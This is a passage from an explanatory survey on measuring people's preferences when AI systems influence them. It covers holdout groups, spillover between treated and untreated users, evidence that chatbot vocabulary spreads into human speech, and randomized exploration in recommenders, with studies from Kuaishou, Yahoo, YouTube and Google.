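Feit and Berman (2018) had already derived a similar square-root rule for marketing in *Test & Roll*. A company tries two versions of an advertisement on part of its list of N customers, then sends the better one to everyone else. The most profitable number of customers per test group is at most √N × s/(2σ), where s is the variation in individual responses and σ reflects how much the company expects the versions to differ. When one option is no advertisement and the company already believes that advertising works, the holdout should be smaller, because the company expects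 to lose sales from the people in it. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) extends this kind of analysis to experiments that can stop early. Both problems are easier than retraining a model, since the company only has to learn which option is best on average.

*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) presents a way to detect whether predictions change the outcomes they predict, which can help determine whether a holdout is necessary.

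### From illness to preferences

When the theory is applied to preferences, the natural counterpart to the illness is what a person would choose without the system. For the jazz listener, untreated risk corresponds to playing 50% of the jazz on offer without a recommender, and the contaminated record to playing 60% with one. A successful risk score makes its own predictions look too high, but the bias runs the other way for a successful recommendation, which makes its prediction look right.

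A more serious difference is that in the medical theory, the illnesses doctors prevent are both the benefit of the score and the contamination of the data. With a recommender, benefit and contamination can occur separately, since it can help a listener find a good record without changing their taste, or change their taste without helping them. The cost formula still applies, but the theorem about naive updating does not automatically hold.

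A company would also have to measure k1 and k2 in a way that contamination does not distort. If it counted plays as benefits, it would credit the recommender with every play that the recommender's own influence had caused, and so overestimate the benefit lost to the holdout. One alternative is to offer users money, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues did with Facebook users.

What listeners want changes as new music comes out and fashions shift, so a single holdout is not enough. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues note that even perfect knowledge of the old risks would not reveal how they have changed since. But drift can be slow. Liley and colleagues found that a fixed model given up-to-date patient records did not become significantly worse at predicting admissions over the period they tested. A fixed recommender would be less protected against drift, because the up-to-date listening histories it relied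 on would be contaminated.

Repeating a holdout is also harder for a recommender than for a clinic. A clinic can draw each new holdout from new pregnancies, but a company that wants to exclude the recommender's lasting effects on users must either recruit newcomers each time or keep the same people off the system for years.

### Why individual tastes need more data

If each of 10,000 people receives one offer of jazz, the company can estimate the average play rate to within about one percentage point. That is enough for a baseline, but not for a recommender that has to learn how tastes differ. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes this point about models that predict which of two answers people will prefer. If 60% of users prefer one answer and 40% the other, choosing by average opinion satisfies only 60%, while a model that correctly predicted each user's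 preference could satisfy everyone.

In the formula, personalization lowers a, the loss that remains with unlimited data, but raises b, because there is more to learn. If b rises a hundredfold to 8,000 and everything else in the worked example stays the same, the best holdout for a million people rises from 10,000 to 100,000. Grouping similar users is a compromise between learning about each user separately and pooling everyone. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* (2022) explains that, in a study of about 72 people, separate learning is slow at first, while pooling is quicker but may personalize less well.

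The error may also fall more slowly than 1/n. *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) finds, both in theory and in simulations, that the gap between a personalized policy and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If k2(n) follows this curve and matches the worked example at 10,000 people, the best holdout for a population of a million is only about 6,300, because each additional person improves the model less. For 100 million it is about 136,000, compared with 100,000 before. Slower learning requires a larger holdout only when the population is large enough.

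Recommenders seem to benefit from very large datasets. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that accuracy on 11 public datasets usually kept rising with sample size, up to 100 million interactions. *Data Efficiency for Large Recommendation Models* (2024) reports that additional historical data eventually brings diminishing returns, which is compatible with accuracy continuing to rise by smaller amounts. Even if each of 10,000 holdout members played 1,000 songs, the company would have only 10 million interactions, so training on the holdout alone might noticeably reduce accuracy.

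Some of the data also has to come from the person whose preferences the model is predicting. *P-GenRM* (2026) describes a model that predicts individual users' preferences between chatbot answers. Its accuracy was about 60% with one earlier comparison per user and 73% with three, and a fourth did not improve it. A holdout provides uncontaminated comparisons only from its own members, but for personalization, a few from every user may be more useful than thousands from other people.

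### Withholding a useful system

Patients in a holdout, whose doctors can't see the score, may get worse care if the score is accurate. Randomized trials can usually be defended against this objection on the grounds that doctors don't yet know which treatment is better. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that a holdout for an established score lacks this defence. If the score helps, the holdout patients lose out, and if it doesn't, there is no reason to use it on anyone.

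Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a holdout everyone gets a worse score, so omitting one would be unethical in many circumstances. A holdout confines the harm to a small group, and in the pre-eclampsia example each woman in that group faces an extra risk of about 1 in 300. This argument is strong if gains to many people can make up for losses to a few, and if no other way of updating works nearly as well.

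Asking for consent would make the burden easier to justify, but volunteers differ from other patients, and a score trained on them may work badly for everyone else. Chislett and colleagues also consider holding out whole hospitals or districts at random. Doctors would then treat all their patients alike, but care would depend on where people live, and a few districts may not represent the country.

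For some systems, even one person's loss is unacceptable. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues represent this case with an infinite k1 and accept that the score will be worse than it could be. No finite k1 reduces the best holdout to zero. In the worked example, raising k1 from 1 to 100 reduces it from 10,000 people to about 895. Someone has to decide whether a holdout is permissible before using the formula to choose its size.

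Chislett and colleagues draw this line between two real systems. They think a holdout for SPARRA could be defensible, because an emergency admission within the next year is rarely imminent and doctors consider much else besides the score. They reject one, even with patients' consent, for the Epic Sepsis Model, which checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Unfortunately, the systems that are most dangerous to withhold also tend to make the most dangerous errors.

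Chislett and colleagues suggest that holdouts may be "trivial" to implement where predictions do not affect well-being, as when a social media company predicts clicks on advertisements. Feeds are less clear-cut, because people whom Guess and colleagues moved to chronological feeds saw more untrustworthy content. An assistant that people rely on for medical questions would be even harder to withhold. But some systems may leave people worse off by their own standards, however much data the systems have. In that case, k2(n) is always greater than k1, and the best holdout under the formula is the whole population.

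Keeping the same people in the holdout for years puts the whole burden on them. Rotating people through it would be fairer, but the baseline would no longer be clean. Showing every user a few random items also spreads the burden, but it leaves nobody unexposed to the AI's influence.

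## How influence still reaches the holdout group

People in a holdout group don't use the recommender, but their friends do. They also choose from what creators publish and speak the same language as everyone else. If the recommender changes their friends, the published content, or the language, it also changes the holdout group and shifts the baseline.

### Other users

Comparing a holdout with treated users relies on the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, under which one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome and the treatment has no hidden versions. Treated users violate the first part whenever they share something with a friend in the holdout, a problem the Twitter study acknowledged in its own comparison.

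Suppose that having the recommender raises jazz from 50% to 56% of a listener's plays. Hearing jazz from friends raises it by as much as 4 more percentage points, in proportion to the share of people who have the recommender.

| Share of people with the recommender | Treated listeners | Holdout listeners | Measured gap | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.4% | 50.4% | 6 points | 6.4 points |
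| 50% | 58.0% | 52.0% | 6 points | 8 points |
| 99% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6 points | 10 points |

The measured gap is always 6 points, so a company that watches only the gap will not notice its baseline moving. Friends usually push the holdout group in the same direction as the treated group, and the comparison then understates the full effect.

One remedy is to randomize clusters, such as circles of friends or whole regions, so that most of a person's contacts end up in the same group as that person. This makes estimates less precise, because members of a cluster resemble each other and each additional member adds less information. With clusters of 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.01 between members, the variance is about 11 times what it would be with individual assignment (1 + 999 × 0.01). A million people then give roughly the precision of 91,000 individually assigned people.

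A company can also vary the size of the holdout from region to region. If holdout listeners play 52% of the jazz where half the population has the recommender and 54% where nearly everyone does, the difference is spillover. If spillover grows in proportion to use, extrapolating to zero users recovers the original 50%. However, this design requires withholding the system from half the people in some regions.

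### Creators and sellers

Creators adapt their work to whatever the dominant system rewards. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe how this distorts tests of new recommenders. Both work at Roblox, a platform for games that its users make. They define the bias as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

Here τ_exp(ρ) is the difference an experiment measures when a share ρ of users has the new system. τ* is the difference the company would see if it replaced the old system for everyone and gave users and creators time to adapt. When ρ is small, the new system runs in an environment that the old one has shaped. Creators have no reason to change their work for a few users, new items get too little exposure to catch on, and most of the training data comes from the old system. The experiment therefore tends to favour the old system.

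Zheng and Zhao report that a redesign of the thumbnail images in a feed had no significant effect in tests before either phase of its launch, but the platform's measures improved after both. Creators had updated their images to suit the new format, which may explain the improvement. Zheng and Zhao also report that changes to ranking algorithms produced small gains in tests and larger ones after launch. Comparisons before and after a launch can pick up unrelated changes, so this evidence is only suggestive.

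A recommender can influence a long-running holdout group by changing what music gets made. When 99% of listeners have the recommender, record labels make music for those listeners. The other 1% choose from that same music, however carefully the company shields them from recommendations.

Zheng and Zhao suggest raising the new system's share in stages, including one at 50%, to see whether the measured effect grows. The 50% stage exposes half the users to a system that the company has not yet decided to adopt, and the result is still only an approximation. Randomizing by region works where suppliers are local, as with restaurants, but not for a record label that sells worldwide.

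Platforms can also randomize suppliers. Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms*, give the example of a boost for new advertisements. If a platform boosts half of them, they climb past the other half, and spillover widens the gap because the two groups compete for the same places. Each advertisement would climb less if the platform boosted them all, so the experiment overstates the effect.

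A design known as counterfactual interleaving tries to correct for this:

1. The platform randomly picks some advertisements as a treatment group and some as a control group, and leaves the rest out of the comparison.
2. It ranks all the advertisements twice, once as if every new one had the boost and once as if none did.
3. It shows users a merged list, in which treated advertisements take their places from the first ranking and control advertisements take theirs from the second.
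4. It settles conflicts over a place at random and fills the gaps with the remaining advertisements.

Merging the two rankings places each advertisement roughly where it would appear if the platform treated all of them alike. The platform has to compute both rankings for every request and keep both experimental groups small to limit conflicts. But Zhu and colleagues found in live tests that feedback loops could still lead to wrong conclusions about a treatment. Advertisers set budgets, and platforms show an advertisement less often once it has spent much of its budget. Extra exposure early in the test therefore reduces exposure later, and the merged list does not correct for this.

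### Shared training data

During an experiment, companies often retrain their models on everyone's behaviour, so each group's recommendations depend partly on what people in the other group did. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

In a simple version of their model, suppose data from a new system would add 4 points to the play rate if all users supplied it, and data from the old system would add 2. Both systems learn equally well from either kind of data. Switching everyone to the new system would gain 2 points from better data. In an experiment that splits users evenly and pools their data, both systems gain 3 points, and the difference disappears. If each system trains only on data from its own half, the new one gains 2 points and the old one gains 1, so the experiment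 detects half of the true difference. Separating the data keeps each system from learning from the other's users, but it also gives each one less data to learn from.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of this leak in a large commercial recommender. The company promoted recently published content in randomly chosen countries. In the other countries, engagement with recent content rose more where users shared more interests with users in the chosen countries, probably because the shared model had learned from the chosen countries which new items people liked. The evidence is a correlation, but it suggests that influence can leak between clusters even when each cluster is a whole country.

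In the simulations, randomizing clusters reduced the bias less than separating the data did, and gave less precise estimates. But unlike separating the data, it did not create a new bias by leaving the models with too little data.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) proposes keeping all the data but weighting it differently for each group's model. A separate model estimates the probability that a record with given features came from the treatment group. Dividing that probability by the treatment group's share of users gives the record's weight in training the treatment model. If the groups are equal in size and 60% of the records of long videos come from the treatment group, every record of a long video gets a weight of 1.2 (0.6/0.5) in the treatment model and 0.8 (0.4/0.5) in the control model. With accurate weights, each model trains on the mix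 of videos that its own group would have produced.

Si tested this in simulated experiments with 1.28 million users each, comparing two formulas for choosing between long and short videos. The table shows the error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, averaged over 100 runs, and how much the estimates varied between runs. The last column shows how often a standard test found a significant difference between two identical systems, which should be in about 5% of runs.

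| Training method | Average error | Spread between runs | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all data | 1.8 points | 0.2 points | 4% |
| Freeze the models | 1.1 points | 0.1 points | 6% |
| Separate the data | −0.3 points | 1.5 points | 94% |
| Weight the data | 0.2 points | 0.4 points | 45% |

Weighting gave the smallest error, but a company that used the standard test would still detect an effect in nearly half of the experiments that had none. It would need a better way to calculate uncertainty and enough computing power to train two recommenders and a weighting model. Zheng and Zhao warn that even just training a separate model for each group can be prohibitively expensive.

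Treated users' behavior has less effect on ranking in a holdout like Twitter's, because a chronological feed has no trained ranking model. The effect is greater when a music service gives its holdout a popularity chart, because treated listeners' plays determine what the holdout sees. The service could calculate a separate chart using only holdout plays, but it would be less reliable because the holdout has so few listeners.

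### Separating change in the user from change in the system

Personalization creates a related problem within each user's data. If a listener plays more jazz after two months, the listener may have changed, or the system may have become better at finding jazz they like. Two experimental designs, CCD-Freeze and CCD-Switch, try to separate these explanations. CCD stands for cookie-cookie-day, after the browser cookies that represented users in an earlier design.

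The earlier design compares people who get a treatment every day with people who get it for only one day. Both groups have the treatment on the day of measurement, so a difference between them should come from their past exposure. But a personalized system has also learned from that exposure, which creates a second difference between the groups. CCD-Freeze removes it by fixing the profile the system uses for each person.

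Suppose a music service wants to know whether its "picked for you" label changes people's taste:

1. Before the test, it saves a profile of each listener and uses only that profile to choose their recommendations.
2. It shows one group the label every day.
3. It shows a second group no label, except that each day a different random few see it for that day only.
4. On day 60, it compares the first group with the few people in the second group who see the label that day.

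| Group | Days 1–59 | Day 60 | Profile in use | Jazz played on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | Label | Label | Saved before the test | 66% |
| One-day | No label | Label | Saved before the test | 60% |

Both groups see the label on day 60, and the profiles for both have stayed fixed, so the 6-point difference comes from changes in the listeners. If the profiles had kept updating, the long-term group might have played 69%, and the service would have mistaken the 3 points due to better targeting for a change in taste.

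CCD-Switch lets profiles keep learning but swaps them for the comparison. People with a long history of the label then get recommendations based on a profile that formed without it, or the reverse. The swap can also show how much the updated profile contributes. Both designs make recommendations worse for the people in the test, because the profile is either out of date or a poor fit. Neither design provides a baseline without the system, because both groups still have a recommender and still influence each other.

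### The wording of language models

Chatbots may have caused a broader spillover by changing how people write and speak. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) used news articles to identify the 20 words in each language that a GPT-4.1 model overused most compared with human writers. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, their use rose by 15.1% on average, while use of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The AI-favoured words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight.

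In written text, journalists may have picked up a word and used it themselves, or pasted it from a chatbot. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) notes that word counts cannot distinguish the two. It also cites estimates of AI involvement in English-language research that range from at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024 to 89% of full biomedical papers in late 2025. However, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts the affected vocabulary at slightly over a thousand of the tens of millions of distinct words in its collection of papers.

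Unscripted speech largely rules out text pasted from an AI. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 22.1 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts before and after 2022. Words associated with AI became about 23% more common on a weighted average, compared with 3% for their synonyms. Of the 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common and six, including "crucial", became less common. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

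*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger case for cause and effect. The study, since extended with recordings up to April 2026, covers 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous. It compares each word that ChatGPT favours with a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids and whose earlier use followed a similar trend.

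In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). It later fell to 15% below that level, after it became known as a sign of AI writing and newer models had begun using it less. Use of other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", stayed elevated. During the same 13-to-18-month period, "delve" was also 32% above its comparison level in education podcasts and 31% above in business podcasts, but only about 9% above in a sample of all kinds of podcasts and 7% below in sports podcasts.

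Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When asked to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 people noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The choice between words is a preference signal, and the chatbot had contaminated it without offering any advice at the time. The experiment took place in a single session, so it did not measure how long the change lasts.

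None of these studies shows a change in language among people who never used AI. Yakura and colleagues argue that chatbot wording can spread to people with no direct exposure, which is plausible because people pick up words from each other, but they illustrate this only with a simulated network. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that the linguist Emily Bender tries not to read AI-generated text but says people send it to her without her knowing that AI wrote it.

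Influence can also spread through institutions. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that AI-written peer reviews already affect the criteria that reviewers apply to all scientific papers. A scientist who never uses AI may still learn to write to meet those criteria.

### When almost everyone uses the system

A 1% holdout inside a population of users shows how people behave without the system while others still use it. That can help someone decide whether to opt out, but it does not show what people would want if the system did not exist. To learn that, researchers need a community that has stayed separate or records from before deployment.

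Separate communities are rarely chosen at random, and their members may differ from everyone else in the tastes researchers want to measure. It is also hard to verify that they are free of AI. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT answers five days after the chatbot's release, and many related sites announced similar rules. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined 3.8 million answers on 170 of the related sites. Use of 56 words that language models favour rose about 14% above its earlier trend, while the largest rise in any of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words was about 7%.

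Relative to comparison words, the rise was about 29% on the third of sites where people edited answers least, and zero on the third where they edited most. The heavily edited sites may not be a good baseline, because Liu could not observe who used AI. People there may have used it less, or something about editing may have kept the telltale words out. The later fall of "delve" in podcasts is another reason not to treat the absence of such words as evidence that AI had no influence.

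A new system cannot have influenced choices recorded before its deployment, but the records can still change later. The Stack Exchange archive stores only the latest version of each answer, so Liu had to check the revision history. Only 1.7% of the edited answers from 2021 and 2022 were first edited after November 2022. Other archives may have no revision history.

Old records also go out of date, so researchers have to guess how behaviour would have changed without the system. Liu's estimate of the rise in AI-favoured words ranged from 10% to 21%, depending on how he extended the earlier trend and weighted the sites. Over longer periods, other events make this harder. In the podcasts, for example, words about the pandemic surged in 2020 and 2021 and then declined. Old records cannot show what people would have thought of a song, product or political question that did not yet exist.

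Finally, records that predate one AI system may still reflect the influence of an earlier one. A Facebook user's likes from 2021 predate ChatGPT, but Facebook had already been ranking feeds for 12 years.

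## Showing some items at random

*Randomized exploration* means showing some items at random, with known probabilities, instead of by predicted appeal. Everyone stays on the system, unlike in a holdout group, but a few slots in each feed go to these random items.

On a music service, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The recommender fills a slot as usual, say with a jazz record.
2. With a small probability, such as 1%, the software discards that record and draws a replacement from a pool in which every record has the same chance.
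3. The software logs the *propensity*, which is the probability with which it showed that item in that situation. With 1,000 records in the pool, the propensity of any one record that the recommender did not pick is 0.001% (1% × 1/1,000).
4. The software records whether the listener plays the record.

Random selection doesn't depend on taste, so a folk record is as likely to reach someone who loves folk as someone who hates it. The average response therefore reflects all listeners, not just those the recommender expects to like folk. Random selection also keeps any genre from dropping out of the log, as folk can when a system keeps favouring jazz. Analysts can use the logged probability of showing each item to reweight the rest of the log.

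### Uniform draws, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling

The simplest scheme inserts items drawn uniformly at random into a finished feed. *Epsilon-greedy* applies the same idea to a system that learns as it goes. With probability ε it picks an item at random, and otherwise it picks the item with the highest estimated appeal so far. With either scheme, the service gives up some plays to get clean data. If listeners play 50% of the recommender's picks and 25% of random items, each random slot loses a quarter of a play on average, so the service gets four responses to random items for every play it loses.

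*Thompson sampling* is more selective. For each item, the system keeps a range of plausible play rates, which is wide when it has little data on the item and narrow when it has a lot. It draws one value from each range and shows the item with the highest value, so it sometimes shows an item it has little data on.

Suppose a listener has played 50% of the jazz and 40% of the folk offered so far, and the system started with no prior assumptions about either. The table shows how often the system would offer folk next.

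| Offers so far (jazz / folk) | Thompson sampling | Epsilon-greedy with ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 10 | 28% | 0.5% |
| 100 / 100 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 / 1,000 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

Thompson sampling loses fewer plays by avoiding clearly unpopular items. If the same listener plays only 10% of metal, uniform draws from the three genres give six responses per lost play, two for each genre. Thompson sampling soon stops offering metal and gets closer to ten responses per lost play, nearly all of them about folk.

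Thompson sampling suits a company looking for the next hit better than it suits anybody who wants a clean record of preferences, because it collects little data on items it estimates the person won't like. If the listener came to love folk after 1,000 offers of each genre, Thompson sampling would almost never detect the change, while epsilon-greedy would still offer folk once in every 200 slots. Propensities under Thompson sampling also change with each response, and the software usually has to estimate them by repeating the draw many times. Uniform draws are more likely to offer something the person doesn't like, but the responses are easier to interpret.

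### Random videos on Kuaishou

The most detailed public example comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app with more than 300 million daily users. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company randomly selected over 200,000 users, after removing bots, and assembled a pool of 7,583 videos, after removing spam such as advertisements. From 22 April to 8 May 2022, each time the recommender sent one of these users a list of videos, there was a fixed probability that the software would replace one video, chosen at random, with another drawn uniformly from the pool. Users did not know about the insertions. The app logged 12 kinds of response, including clicks, likes and viewing time.

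Gao and colleagues kept only the 27,285 users who had received at least ten random videos. These users were shown random videos 1,186,059 times, or about 43 times each, and every video in the pool appeared at least once. The published data also contain about 322 million ordinary recommendations to the same people over a month, so random videos make up about 0.4% of the total.

Older datasets are either much smaller or lack user identities. Open Bandit, for example, has about 24 million interactions logged under Thompson sampling and 2.7 million under uniform draws, but it covers only 80 items, and researchers can't use it to follow a person from one choice to the next.

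KuaiRand has two weaknesses as a clean sample. Kuaishou keeps the insertion probability secret, so outsiders know that each video had a 1 in 7,583 chance of being picked once an insertion happened, but not its overall chance of being shown at random. The dataset also excludes everyone with fewer than ten random exposures, which removed most of the original users and presumably favoured heavy users of the app. How much someone uses an app depends partly on its recommender, so this exclusion may have reintroduced some of the recommender's influence.

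Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Category Means Move*, used KuaiRand to check how misleading ordinary logs are. They compared the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos under ordinary and random exposure. On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when it appeared in the ordinary feed and 13% when it was shown at random.

Differences in which videos people saw most often explain only about a quarter of the average gap between categories. The rest arises because people watched the same videos for less time when they were shown at random. Good matching probably accounts for much of this, since the recommender sends a video to people who are likely to watch it. But the data don't include a video's place in the list or the video it replaced, so Zhang and colleagues could not separate matching from context.

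In the ordinary log, the order of the categories by viewing time was roughly right. It had a correlation of 0.78 with the order in the random log, and the two shared seven of their top ten categories. For clicks, the correlation was only 0.44. A company that wants to know which kinds of video people prefer could therefore rely more safely on ordinary viewing times than on ordinary clicks.

A small amount of random data can also correct a much larger log. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between random and ordinary viewing for each category up to 30 April, then used those gaps to correct ordinary data from the following week. This reduced the average error from 0.185 to 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, while subtracting a single overall gap reduced it only to 0.053. The result is encouraging, but it covers one app, two adjacent periods and only those users who came back.

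### Random songs and random coats

Two earlier datasets contain ratings instead of viewing behaviour. In August and September 2006, Yahoo invited listeners of its LaunchCast internet radio service to rate ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Each song came with a 30-second clip. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compared 5,400 listeners' ratings of the random songs with the ratings the same people had given to songs from that set during normal use. These data are now known as Yahoo R3.

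Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs than for the self-chosen ones. *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms, 2024) reports that, among 2,361 of these listeners, one star was the most common rating for self-chosen songs, followed by five stars. For the random songs, ratings became rarer with each additional star.

The listeners' own reports fit this pattern. About 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs that left them neutral. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, attribute this to the service's design. Rating a song was the only way to change how often it played, so listeners had little reason to rate songs they didn't care about. A service with a skip button might produce a different bias.

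About 1,700 of the study's survey ratings were of songs that the same listener had already rated in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the difference comes mostly from which songs people rate, rather than from people rating more harshly in a survey. It can't rule out harsher survey ratings for songs they had never chosen to rate.

The other dataset, Coat, comes from an imitation online shop. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy from a stock of 300. The workers then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback* (2019) reports that the two sets of ratings have completely different distributions, as they do in the Yahoo data. The workers browsed by filtering and paging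 through the stock, so most of this selection effect came from their own choices. Showing random items corrects for selection by users and by AI systems together, but can't show how much of the effect an AI system caused.

Selection also makes predictions worse. Schnabel and colleagues trained a standard model on the self-chosen ratings and tested it on the random ones. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.15 stars for songs and 0.92 for coats. Reweighting the training data reduced these errors to 0.81 and 0.86.

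### What random slots cost

Suppose a service fills a million slots and listeners play half of what it picks, or 500,000 items. If 1% of the slots are random and listeners play random items half as often, total plays fall by 0.5%, to 497,500. On Kuaishou, people watched about 40% as much of a random video as of an ordinary one. At that ratio, the loss would be 0.6%.

These are not trivial amounts for a large company. The recommender updates that Netflix tested in 2025 raised viewing hours by only 0.37%.

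Learning about one person is much slower than learning about a population. To estimate a listener's play rate for a genre to within about 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a service needs around 100 random offers of that genre. Two genres take 200 random slots, which means 20,000 slots in total if 1% are random. At 100 slots a day, that takes more than six months, and the listener's taste may well change in the meantime. Making 10% of slots random would shorten the wait to 2,000 slots, but the 200 random slots would lead to about 50 fewer plays either way.

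KuaiRand has 43 random videos per user, or about one for each of the 38 categories that Zhang and colleagues studied. One video is almost no evidence of whether a given user likes a category such as cooking, but pooling the data across 27,285 users gives a very precise estimate of average tastes.

Companies can show users fewer irrelevant items by choosing at random only among promising ones. *Online Matching* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a YouTube system that groups users by their past behaviour and, for each group, considers only the new videos closest to its apparent interests. The system scores each video by its estimated appeal plus a bonus for uncertainty, then picks at random from the top five. In one experiment, the videos it picked bypassed the usual ranking and appeared at a fixed position on the screen, so that the existing recommender would not affect how people responded.

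That experiment had two versions, which used 1% and 2% of traffic for exploration. Satisfied engagement in the exploring traffic fell by 0.16% in the smaller version and 0.19% in the larger one. The system then recommended the best discoveries to everyone else, whose engagement rose by 0.08% and 0.15%, respectively. Because the losses affected so little of the traffic, the gains far outweighed them. A separate experiment explored tens of millions of new videos, divided into ten slices, and overall engagement fell by only 0.05%.

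These losses are far smaller than those from uniform draws, but the data are also less clean. A video outside the top five for a user's group cannot appear, and the top five depends on earlier behaviour that the recommender had already influenced.

### Google's test of long-term benefits

The drawbacks of exploration appear immediately, but the benefits may take months to appear and may spread to people who saw no random items. An ordinary experiment misses much of the benefit, because new videos that find an audience among treated users soon reach the control group too.

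Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, dealt with this on a Google short-video platform by splitting both users and videos into groups. They randomly assigned, for example, 5% of users and 5% of videos to each group, and users saw only their own group's videos. The equal shares matter because 5% of users could hardly explore the entire catalogue.

The control group had the usual recommender. In the treatment group, some slots were reserved for videos that were new or had few positive responses. Once a video had received a set number of positive responses, it lost access to those slots and competed normally. Su and colleagues counted only the responses after that point, so a video could not count as a success just because the reserved slots had promoted it.

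| Positive responses after exploration | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration evidently found future hits as well as minor successes. The gap in the seven-day counts kept widening. Su and colleagues attribute this to exploration leading creators in the treatment group to make more videos that could find an audience.

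To test whether users benefit from a larger choice of discoverable videos, Su and colleagues hid a random part of the catalogue from each user in the treatment group for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the fall was larger when they hid more videos and grew over time. Within the range they tested, the number of satisfied users rose roughly linearly with the number of discoverable videos.

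They infer that adding discoverable videos would make more users satisfied. This is plausible, but hiding established videos is not the exact opposite of finding new ones, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. They also measure satisfaction with a model that predicts how users would answer a survey. If the feed has influenced what people say in surveys, the measure contains some of that influence.

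They also tried Thompson sampling in the ranking itself, replacing each video's predicted score with a random draw from its plausible range. This increased the number of videos with over 100 positive responses in a week by 5.3%, far less than the reserved slots had. The number of satisfied users rose over six weeks. The system's uncertainty was highest for new and unpopular videos but about the same for active and inactive users, so it explored unfamiliar videos more without exploring more for users whose tastes were less familiar.

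Exploration improved the training data too. In another test, Su and colleagues trained one model on data from a system that explored and another on data from a system that did not, then used both in the same non-exploring recommender. Users were more satisfied with the model trained on the exploration data, and its advantage grew over three months.

Splitting videos as well as users has its own drawback, because each person has fewer videos to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) describes a test on a live platform that kept the share of viewers at 10% but reduced the share of creators whose new posts those viewers could see from 70% to 10%. Brief views of new and little-known posts fell by 1.2%, and views to the end fell by 19.0%. The system was evidently worse at finding posts that people wanted to finish.

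*PinEqualizer* (2026), which describes Pinterest's exploration system, reports that the company uses the less demanding option, splitting only the users in its tests and counting positive responses to under-explored content. Some of the benefit can still reach the control group, so these tests may underestimate it.

### Exploration in chatbots

Published evidence on random exposure comes almost entirely from recommender systems, and only part of it applies to AI assistants. A chatbot usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities, so a developer could log the probability of a whole answer (its propensity). But those probabilities come from a model already trained on people's ratings. An answer that the model gives a low probability will almost never appear, even if some users would have strongly preferred it.

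Showing items uniformly at random has no direct counterpart for AI that generates text, since a random string of words isn't an answer. A developer could instead prepare several sensible answers that differ in one respect, such as length or bluntness, and choose between them at random. This would give clean comparisons within that set, but people would sometimes get an answer they like less. On medical or legal questions, every answer in the set would have to be safe.

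Random ratings can also be used to test language models that remember their users. *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction* (2026) describes a test on Coat in which models used people's ratings of coats they chose themselves to predict their ratings of random coats. The test used 2,960 ratings from 200 people. The random draw makes this a fairer test than predicting ratings of self-chosen coats. However, the group is small, and because the data don't record the order of each person's ratings, they can't be used to test how well a model follows changes in a person's tastes.

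### Influence that random slots leave in

The system picks these items at random, but the listener responding to them has already been using the recommender. The responses therefore show the listener's current tastes, including any lasting changes the recommender has caused. Random slots can't replace a holdout group that never had the recommender.

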